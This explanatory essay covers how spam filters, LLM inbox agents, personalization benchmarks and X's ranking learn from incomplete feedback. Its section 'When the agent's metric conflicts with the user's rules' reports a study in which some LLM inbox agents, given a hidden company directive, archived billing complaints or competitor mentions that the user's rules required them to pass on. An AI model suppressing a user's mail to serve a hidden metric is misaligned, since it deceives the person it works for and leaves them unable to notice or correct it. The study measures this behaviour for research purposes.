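Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the average odds are 1, and a furniture shop's newsletter has content odds of 1. A user who calls 80% of her mail spam has odds of 4, so the newsletter has an 80% chance of being spam for her. For a user who calls 20% of his mail spam, the chance is 20%. With a cut-off at 50%, the filter hides the newsletter from her but delivers it to him. This has the same effect as giving each person a separate threshold, as Priority Inbox did.

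Chang and colleagues tested this on 1.9 million messages from senders with a mixed record, used as a stand-in for gray mail. When both filters hid 10% of the good messages, the content model alone caught 38.2% of the spam and the personalized version caught 60.8%. Their summary gives a more modest figure of up to 40% more spam caught where false positives are low. Either is a large gain from one number per person. But that number measures how much mail a person rejects, not which mail. If the translator wants mail about gossip but not shoes, and her neighbour wants the reverse, the model can't tell them apart.

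Those results also depended on the assumption that users had labelled all their mail during the training period. Ordinary users report only some of the spam that reaches them, so Chang and colleagues estimated each person's spam count from those reports plus the messages the filter had caught, adjusted for the filter's average precision. In a simulation where users reported a fifth of the missed spam, the share of spam caught rose from 37% to 43%.

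This estimate uses the filter's past decisions as evidence about the user. If the filter has hidden 100 of the translator's messages and its average precision is 90%, her profile gains 90 spam messages, although she has judged none of them. If she would have wanted 40 of the 100, the profile counts 30 too many as spam, which lowers her threshold, and the filter hides more of her mail.

### The spam folder nobody opens

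Computer scientists have a model for this situation called apple tasting, which goes back to Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. The name comes from a toy problem that *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) sets in a packaging plant, where a learner has to recognize bad apples by sight. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give spam filtering as an example. Each round has the same steps:

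1. An apple arrives, and the learner sees what it looks like.
2. The learner decides whether to taste it or throw it away.
3. If the learner tastes the apple, it finds out whether the apple was good. If not, it finds out nothing.
4. Tasting a rotten apple counts as a mistake, and so does throwing away a good one, even though the learner never hears about the latter.

Delivering a message corresponds to tasting, and sending it to an unread spam folder corresponds to throwing it away.

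This one-sided feedback is a serious problem for learners that update only when they make a mistake. The best known is the perceptron, which adds up the weights of a message's features and classifies the message as spam if the total is above zero. After a mistake, it raises the weights of that message's features if the message was spam and lowers them if it was ham.

Suppose the translator's shoe shop and her daughter's school send their mail through the same bulk-mailing platform. The perceptron has three features, whose weights all start at zero, and each correction changes a weight by 1.

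| Message | Score | Where it goes | What she does | Weights afterwards (platform, shop, school) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe sale | 0 | Inbox | Reports it | 1, 1, 0 |
| School form | 1 | Spam folder | Never sees it | 1, 1, 0 |
| School trip notice | 1 | Spam folder | Never sees it | 1, 1, 0 |

Nothing in this process will ever lower the school's score. The weights go up when spam gets through, but they can't come down, because a wrongly hidden message never produces a correction. Mail from anyone else who starts using the platform will also go to the folder. The provider's records look excellent because the translator has stopped complaining.

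Now suppose the provider delivers a small random share of the mail that the filter would hide, including the trip notice. The translator reads it and keeps it. The filter had predicted spam, so this counts as a mistake, and the weights become 0, 1 and −1. The school's next message scores −1 and goes to the inbox, while the next shoe sale scores 1 and goes to the spam folder, as she wanted. One correction was enough, but she could make it only because the provider delivered the notice despite the filter's prediction.

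If the school writes once a week and the provider releases 1 hidden message in 20, the first release will take 20 weeks on average, and there is a 7% chance that none of the school's messages will be released within a year. If the translator also gets 100 real spam messages a week, about 5 of them will reach her inbox. Releasing 1 in 100 would cut that to about one a week, but would raise the chance that the school's messages all stay hidden for the year to 59%.

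A provider can do better by pooling data from its users. If the school sends the same notice to 400 families, a release rate of 1 in 100 puts about four copies in inboxes on the first day. Pooling won't help with a client who writes only to the translator, and it assumes the families agree about the school.

Hotmail ran a system of this kind by polling volunteers. It chose messages at random, whether they were heading for the inbox, the junk folder or deletion, and asked about a copy of each, so the filter's decision on the original could stand. The poll did not cover mail that Hotmail rejected immediately, such as mail from senders on its block lists, so it would not have revealed senders who were listed by mistake.

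Helmbold and colleagues worked out what the missing feedback costs. Take a learner that, with full feedback, would deliver at most *S* spam messages and hide at most *H* wanted ones. They convert it into a learner that copes with one-sided feedback by sometimes tasting at random, and Raman and colleagues give the bound on its expected number of mistakes over *T* messages:

S + 2√(T × H)

The second term balances extra spam delivered against repeated errors. If the learner releases hidden mail with probability *q*, it delivers at most *qT* extra spam messages on average. Each error that hides wanted mail happens about 1/*q* times before a release exposes it, which adds *H*/*q* mistakes. The sum is smallest when *q* is √(*H*/*T*), which makes each part √(*T* × *H*). With 10,000 messages, *S* at 20 and *H* at 4, the best release rate is 2%, and the bound is 420 mistakes instead of 24. Over a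 million messages, the bound rises to 4,020 mistakes but falls from 4.2% of the mail to 0.4%.

When feedback is one-sided, the difficulty of learning depends on whether mail is wanted or unwanted by default. Raman and colleagues compare two simple cases, which in terms of mail are a single unwanted sender and a single wanted sender. With full feedback, a learner needs at most one mistake in either case. With one-sided feedback, the unwanted sender is still easy to find, because the learner can deliver everything until that sender turns up. The single wanted sender is much harder to find, and the expected number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of messages. Raman and colleagues also show that learning remains possible when some labels are wrong, though the learner's loss grows slightly faster.

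Random choice isn't strictly necessary. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that if a learner can learn a class of rules from full feedback, it can also learn that class from one-sided feedback without randomness. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that chooses which item to judge next, as a provider could choose which messages in a full spam folder to check.

All of these models assume that the filter learns a message's true label once it releases the message to the inbox. In practice, a user may ignore a released advertisement without reporting it, and the filter will then record it as legitimate mail.

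### Asking about selected messages

A provider could also ask the user directly. Sculley (2007), in *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering*, tested filters that classify each message as it arrives and then decide whether to request a label for it. The decision depends on *d*, the distance between the message's score and the cut-off. A small *d* means that the filter is unsure. Applied to the translator's mail, with illustrative settings, three of Sculley's rules work out as follows:

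| Rule | Chance of a request when *d* is 0.1 | Chance of a request when *d* is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask with probability b/(b + *d*), with b = 0.1 | 50% | 9% |
| Ask with probability e^(−γ*d*), with γ = 4 | 67% | 2% |
| Ask only if *d* is below 0.5 | 100% | 0% |

The school's messages have a score of 1. Under the top rule, the translator would get a question about one in 11 of them, and her answer would release the rest. Under the bottom rule, she would never get a question, and the filter would stay "never in doubt, but never correct", as Sculley describes a learner stuck in this way.

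In practice, the bottom rule did well because the filters tended to make low-confidence mistakes before high-confidence ones. On two TREC collections, with 92,189 and 37,822 messages, selective requests needed as little as a tenth of the labels that random requests needed for the same performance. The filters also requested fewer labels as they improved, and by the end of one test, two of the rules were requesting them for fewer than 1% of messages. Sculley concludes that a mail program might ask its user about only one or two messages a day.

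The experiments supplied a careful TREC label for every request, but a real user would ignore some requests and answer others incorrectly. The requests also have to include mail that the filter classifies as spam, so the user must be willing to look at some of it.

Sculley's *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) deals with users who never check their spam folder. It reports that the apple tasting conversion can request more labels than it needs, and that some learners do well without any conversion. These learners update after mistakes and after correct decisions that were too close to the cut-off.

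The translator's inbox shows how this could help. Suppose her bank uses the same platform as the school, and its statement arrives with a score of −0.5. An ordinary perceptron delivers the statement and leaves its weights unchanged. A learner that requires a margin of 1 also delivers it, but because the score is too close to the threshold, it lowers the weights involved, including the platform's, which falls from 1 to 0. The school's score then drops to 0, and its next message reaches the inbox without any random release. This only works because the bank and the school share a feature, so a hidden sender that shares none with the delivered mail would stay hidden.

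### What happens when users correct the filter

Outsiders can't see how the spam filters in Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo learn, but they can open accounts and watch what the filters do. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues did this during the 2020 US election for *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022). They created 102 accounts, 34 on each service, and signed them up for mail from 236 candidates for president, the Senate and the House. The accounts received 318,108 emails between July and November.

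The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched. In these accounts, Gmail sent 67.6% of the mail from right-wing candidates to spam, compared with 8.2% of the mail from left-wing candidates. Outlook sent 95.8% of left-wing candidates' mail to spam and 75.4% of right-wing candidates' mail. Yahoo's spam rate was also higher for left-wing candidates, by 14.2 percentage points.

They used the other 12 accounts on each service to test the effect of user behaviour. In four accounts they opened every message, in four they kept moving everything from the inbox to spam, and in four they kept rescuing everything from the spam folder. On Gmail, the corrections had a large effect:

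| What the researchers did on Gmail | Left-wing mail sent to spam | Right-wing mail sent to spam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Moved all inbox mail to spam, five times | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Moved all spam to the inbox, five times | 0% | 5.34% |

Reading the mail made almost no difference on any of the three services, although Priority Inbox treats opening a message as a sign of importance. Moving mail out of spam also had very little effect on Outlook and Yahoo. On Outlook, the share of mail going to spam fell by 5 points for the left and 8.3 points for the right.

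So a Gmail user who rescued campaign mail from the spam folder could largely reverse the filter's decisions. Because the researchers moved every message from every candidate, the experiment can't show whether Gmail changed how it filtered political mail in general or only mail from the senders the user had rescued. Both kinds of correction also require the user to act, and Iqbal and colleagues think few undecided voters would, since people rarely open their spam folders.

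The audit became famous for the gap between the parties in how much of their mail went to spam. That gap is not a difference in error rates, because the accounts had no real users who could want or not want the mail. Every message in the spam folder was a mistake if signing up for a candidate's list means wanting everything the candidate sends, but some of those decisions may have been right if the standard is what most recipients think of that mail.

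When Iqbal and colleagues matched left-wing and right-wing emails on features such as length, links and vocabulary, the gap remained. They could not match the emails on how other recipients had reacted to each sender. They acknowledge that the filters may have learned from voters who marked campaign mail as spam and then filtered other voters' mail the same way. That would be another case of the gray mail problem, in which some people's reports determine what others see.

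Google's account is compatible with this. A Google spokesperson told Snopes (*Is Gmail ‘Actively Suppressing’ Emails from Republicans?*) that Gmail classifies mail according to users' behaviour and feedback. Krebs on Security (2025) reports another explanation, that some campaigns send mail to spam traps (addresses that exist to catch careless bulk senders), which damages a sender's reputation whatever its politics. The same article calls the audit debunked and attributes it to political consultants, but computer scientists at North Carolina State University wrote it.

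Google has since tried giving recipients more say over what counts as spam. In a pilot programme described by the FEC, the US election finance regulator, mail from participating campaigns skipped Gmail's spam algorithm. Gmail showed a notice with each sender's first email, asking whether the recipient wanted to keep receiving mail from that sender, and handled later messages according to the recipient's feedback. This removed the one-sided feedback for those senders, but it also put their mail in front of every recipient at least once. The pilot ran from September 2022 to January 2023, according to Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*.

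Donations can be used to measure the effect of hidden mail without relying on users to correct the filter. In the New York Post article *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, Barrabi (2026) reported on a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, who estimated that the Republican fundraising platform WinRed lost 142,126 first-time donations during two periods of heavy spam filtering in 2025. People who would have donated presumably had some use for the emails, but the estimate leaves out everyone who was glad not to get them. The $117M total also works out to more than $800 per missing donation, so it probably includes later gifts.

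In September 2026 Google started a permanent programme that makes it easier for verified political senders to get past Gmail's spam filters, provided that users report no more than 0.3% of a sender's mail as spam over 14 days (Campaigns & Elections, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, 2026). Republican strategists welcomed the change, while some Democrats objected that it gave campaigns special treatment. Spam Resource (2026), a blog about email delivery, called the requirements solid on paper but warned that loose enforcement could bring a surge of unwanted mail.

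Even under strict enforcement, the result would depend heavily on the few people who report spam. A campaign that sends one email to 100,000 people can receive 300 reports and stay within the limit. If 40,000 of the recipients didn't want the email and 1 in 200 of those reported it, the campaign would receive 200 reports and pass.

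## Language-model inbox agents: the agent's own labels and the owner's

A spam filter only decides whether a message should reach the translator. Assistants built on language models also read the mail that reaches her, list what she needs to do about it and draft her replies. According to Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, the AI Inbox page in Gmail has one section that suggests to-dos, such as paying a bill by its due date, and another that summarizes topics to catch up on, such as a coming trip or a recent purchase.

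Google previewed AI Inbox in January 2026 and at first released it only to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan. It then extended the feature to two cheaper plans (Android Authority, 2026) and, in October, to paying business customers (Mehta, 2026, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*). AI Inbox works only in English and only in the US.

Gmail tries to identify a user's "VIPs" to decide which mail is important. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* names three of the signals it uses: whom the user emails often, who is in their contacts, and what relationships it can infer from message text. Neither the announcement nor the help page gives an error rate or defines a correct choice. A single definition would be hard to write. Google's Blake Barnes told Fortune (2026) that people differ in what they would want from a perfect email assistant.

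Users can mark a to-do as done, remove it, or rate it as good or bad, but only after AI Inbox has shown it. The help page lists no way to report an email that AI Inbox missed. AI Inbox also considers only mail in Gmail's "Primary" tab. If Gmail files the school's form under "Promotions" because it came from a bulk-mailing platform, AI Inbox can't suggest filling it in, and the translator has nothing to rate. AI Inbox also leaves out messages that the user archives, deletes, mutes or snoozes. That keeps the list short, but people often snooze an email because it needs work.

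Google may soon let its language model, Gemini, act on the list it makes. *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes text in the Gmail app suggesting that Gemini will carry out tasks and wait for the user's confirmation before it sends an email. Google would learn from each confirmation or refusal whether the user approved that draft, but would learn nothing about the emails that Gemini never offered to answer.

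### The agent's own records

Checking an assistant's choices requires knowing the inbox owner's wishes. Lucca collected them for Foyer, an inbox agent that one person runs on their own server to handle mail in Italian and English. Foyer gives each email a type, such as request or newsletter, and an urgency, and assigns it to one of the owner's projects. In the design Lucca tested, three yes-or-no switches then determine what Foyer does. It drafts a reply if the email needs one, creates a task if the email needs action within 48 hours, and ignores the email if it is noise.

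Foyer's database stored a type for every email, but the agent had assigned those types and nobody had checked them. Comparing the agent's answers with these types would have given it a perfect score.

Lucca read the program's code and found that it, used a list of keywords, not a language model, to assign types to new mail. It labeled an email an offer if it contained "price" or "quote". If not, it checked for "help" or "request" to label it a request, then for "status" or "issue" to label it an update. Everything else was "other". These rules would label a client's question "Can you help me with the price list?" as an offer. Some older entries came from a language model that had sorted the mail in batches.

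### Labels from the owner

Lucca drew emails from each of the seven stored types for the owner to judge. A random sample would have contained few examples of the rarer labels, because 39% of the emails had the stored type "other" and 94% had the stored urgency "low". He also kept each thread together when dividing the emails into training and test sets. In an earlier division he had separated some threads, and four test emails had near-copies in the training set.

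For each email, Lucca froze the input a model would receive: the sender, subject, date, channel and first 1,500 characters of the body. Every system then answered questions about the same text, even if Foyer later changed. In an earlier version of the study, Lucca had mistakenly calculated some results from copies cut to 700 characters. When he recalculated them with the full 1,500, the number of emails that one system wrongly ignored rose from 4 to 7.

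The owner labelled the emails over two days in October 2026. After Lucca excluded private family mail and empty messages, 231 remained. The owner classed 132 of them as updates, 53 as newsletters and 20 as requests, with a few in each of three other types. The owner judged that 60 needed a reply and 119 were noise.

Foyer's stored types matched the owner's labels 28% of the time. A program that called every email an update would have been right 57% of the time.

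Some of the errors came from a change in the categories. After the first day, Lucca dropped "client" as a type because it describes the sender and not the message, but Foyer had stored it for 32 emails. If all 32 counted as correct, the score would rise from 64 emails (28%) to 96 (42%), still well below 57%. The sample was also deliberately uneven, so 28% is not an estimate for ordinary mail. When Lucca reweighted the sample to match how often each stored type occurred in the database, the figure fell to 13%.

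Lucca concludes that the stored type "had never carried information", which slightly overstates the case. Accuracy favours a program that always gives the most common answer, even though it never finds a request. Macro-F1 is fairer here because it scores each type separately, combining the share of that type's emails the system found with the share of its picks that were right, and then averages the scores so that rare types count as much as common ones. The stored types had a macro-F1 of 0.21, compared with 0.12 for calling everything an update, so they were poor but carried some information.

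The owner's labels also have a weakness, because they began as language-model proposals. On the first day, two models proposed a type and an urgency for each email, and the owner confirmed or corrected them. The owner kept 110 of 115 proposed types and 104 of 115 proposed urgencies. The proposals may have been very good, or the owner may have accepted some only because they looked reasonable. With an assistant's help, the owner later revised all the labels to fit the final definitions.

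### What kind of email, and whether to answer it

To find out how far other people shared the owner's judgements, Lucca asked two annotators to label 60 of the emails from scratch. They saw the sender, subject, date and body, but none of the existing labels. He measured their agreement with the owner by kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of emails on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept their totals of yeses and noes but assigned them to emails at random.

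| Question | First annotator and owner | Second annotator and owner | The two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of message | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Urgency | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Is it noise? | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Does it need a reply? | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The owner thought that 18 of the 60 emails needed a reply, and each annotator thought that 5 did. By chance, the owner and an annotator would both say yes to 18/60 × 5/60 = 2.5% of the emails and both say no to 42/60 × 55/60 = 64.2%, so the expected agreement, pₑ, is about 0.667. A kappa of 0.15 means that the first annotator agreed with the owner on 43 emails (72%), only one more than an annotator who said no to everything would have. The totals imply that the first annotator picked out only 3 of the 18 emails that the owner wanted to answer, and the second only 2.

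Sixty emails is a small sample, and the 95% intervals for both of these kappas include zero. But their upper ends, 0.39 and 0.28, are still far below the lower ends of the intervals for message type, 0.68 and 0.74. The close agreement on type offers little reassurance about an agent that drafts replies, because a judgement about replying triggers the draft.

According to Lucca, the reply label reflects the owner's threshold for what deserves an answer. The translator, for example, answers her friend's jokes, and another person with the same friend might not. But the annotators also did not know who the senders were to the owner, or what the owner had already settled by phone. The owner may also have been careless, as people often are when they sort spam. Nobody asked the owner to label the same emails again a few weeks later, which would have shown how much of the disagreement came from the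 owner's inconsistency.

Some evidence suggests that the owner's answers followed a pattern. Lucca trained a logistic regression classifier on the owner's labels, using the words and two-word phrases in each email, and tested it on threads it had not seen. It predicted the owner's reply labels with 83% accuracy, compared with 74% for always saying no. When Lucca scored the systems against either annotator instead of the owner, the classifier no longer ranked first on the reply question, as expected if it had learned the owner's habits.

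Another result fits less well with the idea of a personal threshold. Gemma 4 31B, an open language model from Google, had seen none of the owner's labels, yet it matched the owner's reply labels on 80.5% of the 231 emails. Its published scores imply a kappa of about 0.5, much higher than either annotator's on the smaller set. If the label depended mainly on the owner's private standards, a model should not have done so much better than two people reading the same text. During the rounds of proposals and revision, the owner's labels may have moved towards those a language model would give. A set of labels that the owner made without suggestions could settle this, but it would need many more than 60 labels.

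### Facts that one email doesn't contain

The owner can supply some information with less effort than labelling every email. Foyer needs the sender's relationship to the owner, for example client, supplier or relative. Lucca asked three models to work this out from the text of a single message, choosing among eight relationships. The best was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing "service". He then copied the relationship from another labelled email with the same address. This was possible for 63% of the emails and right for 98.6% of those.

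Google's list of signals for AI Inbox includes the user's contacts and relationships inferred from message text. In Lucca's inbox, where a record of known senders was available, it was a much better guide than message text. The record doesn't help with new senders, so Lucca suggests that the agent ask the owner about them instead of guessing.

Assigning emails to projects gave a similar result. On 352 emails from a larger collection, Nimble v4-max, a model built to choose among fixed options, was right 28% of the time when it saw only the project names. Its accuracy rose to 68% when it also saw one line from the owner about each of the 18 projects, describing what the project was and what its emails were about. The classifier trained on the owner's labels reached 76%. The 18 descriptions therefore brought most of the improvement that hundreds of labelled emails did, at least for a question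 that is easier to put into words than which jokes deserve a reply.

### What a missed email costs

Lucca's classifier had the highest accuracy on every question, although on each of them at least one language model was close enough that the difference could be due to chance. It looked worse when he combined the answers into actions. According to the owner's labels, 68 of the 231 emails needed a reply or a task. The classifier dismissed 12 of these as noise, while a smaller version of Gemma, Gemma 4 26B, dismissed only 3. Gemma made up for this with a great deal of unnecessary activity:

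| | Missed emails | Useless tasks | Useless drafts | Noise left in the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 12 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3 | 19 | 21 | 40 |

To compare them, Lucca put a price on each kind of mistake:

cost = c × missed + useless tasks + 0.5 × useless drafts + noise left

How bad a missed email is compared with a useless task depends on the owner. If it is *c* times as bad, the classifier's total penalty is 12*c* + 2 + 3.5 + 4, or 12*c* + 9.5, and Gemma's is 3*c* + 19 + 10.5 + 40, or 3*c* + 69.5. When *c* is 10, the classifier's penalty is 129.5 and Gemma's is 99.5. The two are equal when *c* is about 6.7, so the classifier is better for owners who put *c* below that, and Gemma is better for those who put it higher.

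The other penalties are choices too. Suppose the translator skims past noise so quickly that leaving it in the inbox carries a penalty of 0.1 instead of 1. The totals become 12*c* + 5.9 for the classifier and 3*c* + 33.5 for Gemma, which tie when *c* is about 3.1. If her penalty for a missed email is 5, she would switch from the classifier to Gemma, even though that penalty and her judgment of each email haven't changed.

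An adjustable threshold, like the personal ones in Priority Inbox, can also change the ranking. Lucca made the classifier less likely to call an email noise, choosing the cut-off with the lowest cost on the training emails when *c* was 10. The classifier then missed 7 emails instead of 12 but left 33 pieces of noise, and its cost at that value of *c* fell from 129.5 to 109.5. The remaining gap of 10 between the classifier and Gemma is far too small to be reliable, since the 95% interval runs from an advantage of 57 for the classifier to an advantage of 81 for Gemma.

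The rule for combining the answers mattered about as much as the choice of system. In the results above, an email that a system labelled both "noise" and "needs a reply" was treated as noise. When Lucca gave the reply or task label priority instead, the adjusted classifier missed only 4 emails and its cost dropped to 81.5, below Gemma's. But the two rules produced almost the same cost, 259 and 261, in a larger collection of 722 emails, which included many that Lucca had picked because he expected language models to get them wrong. Gemma's cost on that collection was much higher, at 376, but the comparison favoured the classifier, both because of those difficult emails and because the owner saw the classifier's answer as the first suggestion when labelling most of the collection.

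All of these costs depend on the owner's reply labels, which the annotators hardly shared. In the formula, a missed email is one the owner wanted to answer or act on. If the first annotator owned the inbox and wanted to answer far fewer emails, there would be fewer to miss, and a system that ignored more mail would look better at the same value of *c*.

The owner changed Foyer after seeing the results. It now copies relationships from known contacts and uses a language model to classify most new mail. In the first six days, it processed 129 emails and ignored 63 of them as noise. Its database records those 63 decisions but not whether they were right, so the owner would have to label a new sample to find out.

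### Users invented for a benchmark

Results from one inbox may not apply to anyone else's, and real inboxes are hard to share. Lucca published his code but kept the emails private. Many researchers avoid the problem by inventing users. They write down a user's preference, generate behaviour that expresses it, and test whether a model can infer the preference from the behaviour. The written preference serves as the ground-truth label, so no real user has to provide one.

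*PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 such people with more than 20,000 preferences. GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, turned each preference into a conversation of two to six turns in which the user asks for help with something else. For example, an email the user wants polished may reveal what they like to eat. The tested model reads a long history of these conversations and answers a new request from the same user. In the multiple-choice version, all four answers are sensible, but only one suits this user. Leading models of 2025 were right 37% to 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers also trained a much smaller model on their data. It reached 53%, or 55% when it kept a short written memory of each user.

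GPT-5 also checked the questions and rejected those that a model could answer without the history and those in which more than one option suited the preference. Only about 30% of the generated questions remained. This filtering makes the test cleaner, but it removes cases in which the evidence about a person supports two answers. Such cases are common in real inboxes. For instance, the translator's friend might want an answer to the joke today or might not care.

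In *PERSONATRAIL*, Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026) moved the invented users onto real websites. The researchers fixed a preference, such as a favourite genre of books, and had a language-model agent browse a site for five to eight different items, expressing that preference through the site's own categories and filters. They then tested agents with vague requests, such as "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy". Without the browsing history, GPT-5.4-mini found a page that satisfied the literal request in 80% of the tasks involving one website, but it never fully succeeded, which also required choosing the right site and respecting the preference. With a memory built from the history, it fully succeeded in 59% of these tasks, an improvement that a developer would have missed by measuring only whether the agent had found a book.

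A third benchmark, from *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers longer histories and several ways of expressing a preference. It uses 100 invented users with 13 preferences each. In the easiest version, the user states a preference outright. In the hardest, the model has to infer it from remarks in several conversations. The better models' scores fell as the preferences became less explicit and as the researchers added unrelated conversation.

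Guo and colleagues also found that multiple-choice questions can inflate a model's score. If a user dislikes phone calls, for example, three of the answers may suggest calling someone and the fourth may suggest writing. A model can pick the odd one out without knowing anything about the user. When the researchers showed one option at a time and asked whether it was suitable, scores were typically closer to chance.

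A high score on any of these tests shows that a model can recover a preference that somebody deliberately put into the evidence. An assistant that can't do this will probably struggle with subtler evidence, but the score doesn't show how often real behaviour reflects what a person wants. On reflection, the translator thinks that mail from her landlord, her daughter's school and the tax office belongs at the top. A benchmark writer who started from that preference would generate a week in which she opened all three emails and skipped the shoe sale, but in the real week she did the opposite. Yang and colleagues discarded browsing sessions that were inconsistent with the assigned preference, so their data could not have included a person like her.

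Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their invented users may not represent real populations and that each user has one stable preference per matter. Guo and colleagues call their work "a controlled diagnostic benchmark", not a complete simulation of real users. They also avoided predictable preferences, such as a dislike of fast food, so that models could not succeed by common sense. A low score might therefore understate how well an assistant would do with an ordinary person, whose tastes are often easy to guess.

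### When the agent's metric conflicts with the user's rules

Invented users are better suited to testing whether an agent follows rules it already has. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, gave agents an inbox of 20 messages and a product manager's triage preferences. For each message, the agent had to forward it to the user, flag it as urgent, draft a reply or archive it. The researchers had written a correct action for every message in advance.

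The agents' instructions also contained a directive that the user could not see. It stated that the company had been getting attention over a topic (billing complaints in some inboxes, a competing product in others) and that messages on this topic would count against the agent's performance metric. The agent could therefore improve its metric by hiding messages that the user's rules required it to pass on.

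Zaman and colleagues measured this with a suppression rate. Suppose an inbox has 5 billing complaints and 10 other messages that should reach the user, and the agent archives or answers 3 of the complaints and 1 of the others. Its error rate is 0.6 for the complaints and 0.1 for the other messages, so its suppression rate is the difference, 0.5. Because of the subtraction, a careless agent that mishandles every topic equally would get a rate of 0.

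The researchers ran 1,080 trials with six models, varying how the instructions described the agent's duties. The strictest instructions forbade the agent to let a message's topic affect how it handled the message, and the most permissive explicitly allowed manipulation. Four models acted on this permission, with average suppression rates ranging from 0.25 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 0.72 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 0 in nearly every condition. GPT-5.5 was close to 0 with permission and reached only 0.057 when the instructions merely encouraged selfishness. When the instructions forbade suppression, five of the models stayed below 0.06, but Llama's rate was 0.198.

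The company's directive conflicted with the user's rules, and the test measured which of them each model followed, so the results don't show that the agents had aims of their own. The highest rates came from conditions that explicitly permitted manipulation, which Zaman and colleagues consider untypical of real products. They used only six hand-written inboxes and one wording for each condition. The rates describe models available in June 2026, and later models may behave differently.

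Zaman and colleagues also varied how strongly the instructions stressed the performance metric. The effect was small on average, and they conclude that such verbal incentives matter little, but the models differed. The effect was close to zero for Claude and GPT-5.5. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was almost as large as the effect of changing the agent's described duties (0.203 compared with 0.210), and for Grok 4 it was larger (0.187 compared with 0.166). Companies that use either of those models should be careful what they tell an inbox agent about performance targets.

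The product manager would have trouble noticing any of this, because archived complaints produce no corrections. An agent that kept records like Foyer's would store them as noise. If developers later trained a new model on those records, it would learn to archive billing complaints even without the directive. To catch the problem, someone would have to sample the archived mail and ask the product manager to judge it.

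## Ranking on X compared with what users say they want and value

The translator also has an account on X (called Twitter until July 2023). She could miss almost any post there without harm, so no later consequence, such as an overdue tax bill, will reveal the filter's mistakes. X's software ranks posts by predicting what she will do with them. Researchers have compared its rankings with two other possible labels: users' answers about individual posts, and the values users say they hold.

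### How X turns predictions into a score

When the translator opens her default feed, "For You", the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, selects 50 and shows her 35, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code that X has made public. Some candidates come from accounts she follows and others from strangers. For each post, a model predicts about sixty things, such as the chance that she will like it, reply to it or mute its author, and how many seconds she will spend looking at it. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements:

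score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each *p* is a prediction that the model learns to make from users' past behaviour, and each *w* is a weight that people at X choose. Every action therefore has its own label, such as whether the user replied to a post. The correct answer for a whole post is a weighted list of these actions, whereas Priority Inbox used a single yes-or-no label.

X published the weights in August 2026, and Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, lists them. Suppose the translator follows two accounts that don't follow her back. One belongs to a colleague, who has posted advice on clients who pay late. The other belongs to a politician she can't stand but likes to keep an eye on. With August's weights and some invented predictions, their posts score as follows:

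| Prediction | Weight | Colleague's post | Politician's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20%, adds 0.10 | 2%, adds 0.01 |
| Reply | 5 | 1%, adds 0.05 | 8%, adds 0.40 |
| Reading time | 0.004 per second | 20 seconds, adds 0.08 | 40 seconds, adds 0.16 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1%, subtracts 0.04 | 0.3%, subtracts 0.13 |
| Total | | 0.19 | 0.44 |

The politician's post scores well ahead because the model predicts that she will argue with him. If she didn't follow him, X would multiply the post's score by 0.75, and the resulting 0.33 would still keep it ahead.

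If the chance of "not interested" rose from 0.3% to 0.9%, the politician's total would drop to 0.18, which would reverse the order. So her dislike of the post lowers its score if the model predicts she will press the button, and raises it if the model predicts she will write a reply. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, an analysis of the 2023 version, welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their feeds by teaching the algorithm what they don't want, but also called for more explicit and intuitive controls.

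According to a comment in the source code, the weights reflect how often people take each action as well as what X values. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20, forty times the 0.5 for a like, partly because people rarely do it. A 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a copied link each add 0.10 to the score. JOPR also rejects a popular claim that one report, with a weight of −234, cancels 468 likes. The formula multiplies each weight by the chance that this particular viewer will take that action, and doesn't count the reports or likes the post has already received.

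X changes the weights often. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists weights of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like in the 2023 code. By December 2026, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had reached −55.72, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Those two changes alone would move the example scores to 0.22 and 0.41. Each revision changes which posts count as good choices, even if what users want stays the same.

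### What users said about the tweets chosen for them

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audits an earlier version of the algorithm. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the US installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them. The extension covered the page while recording so that nobody read the tweets early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed.

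The participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, shuffled together. For each tweet, they judged which emotions the author was expressing and reported how the tweet made them feel. If it was political, they also rated its leaning and said whether it was hostile to the author's political opponents and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

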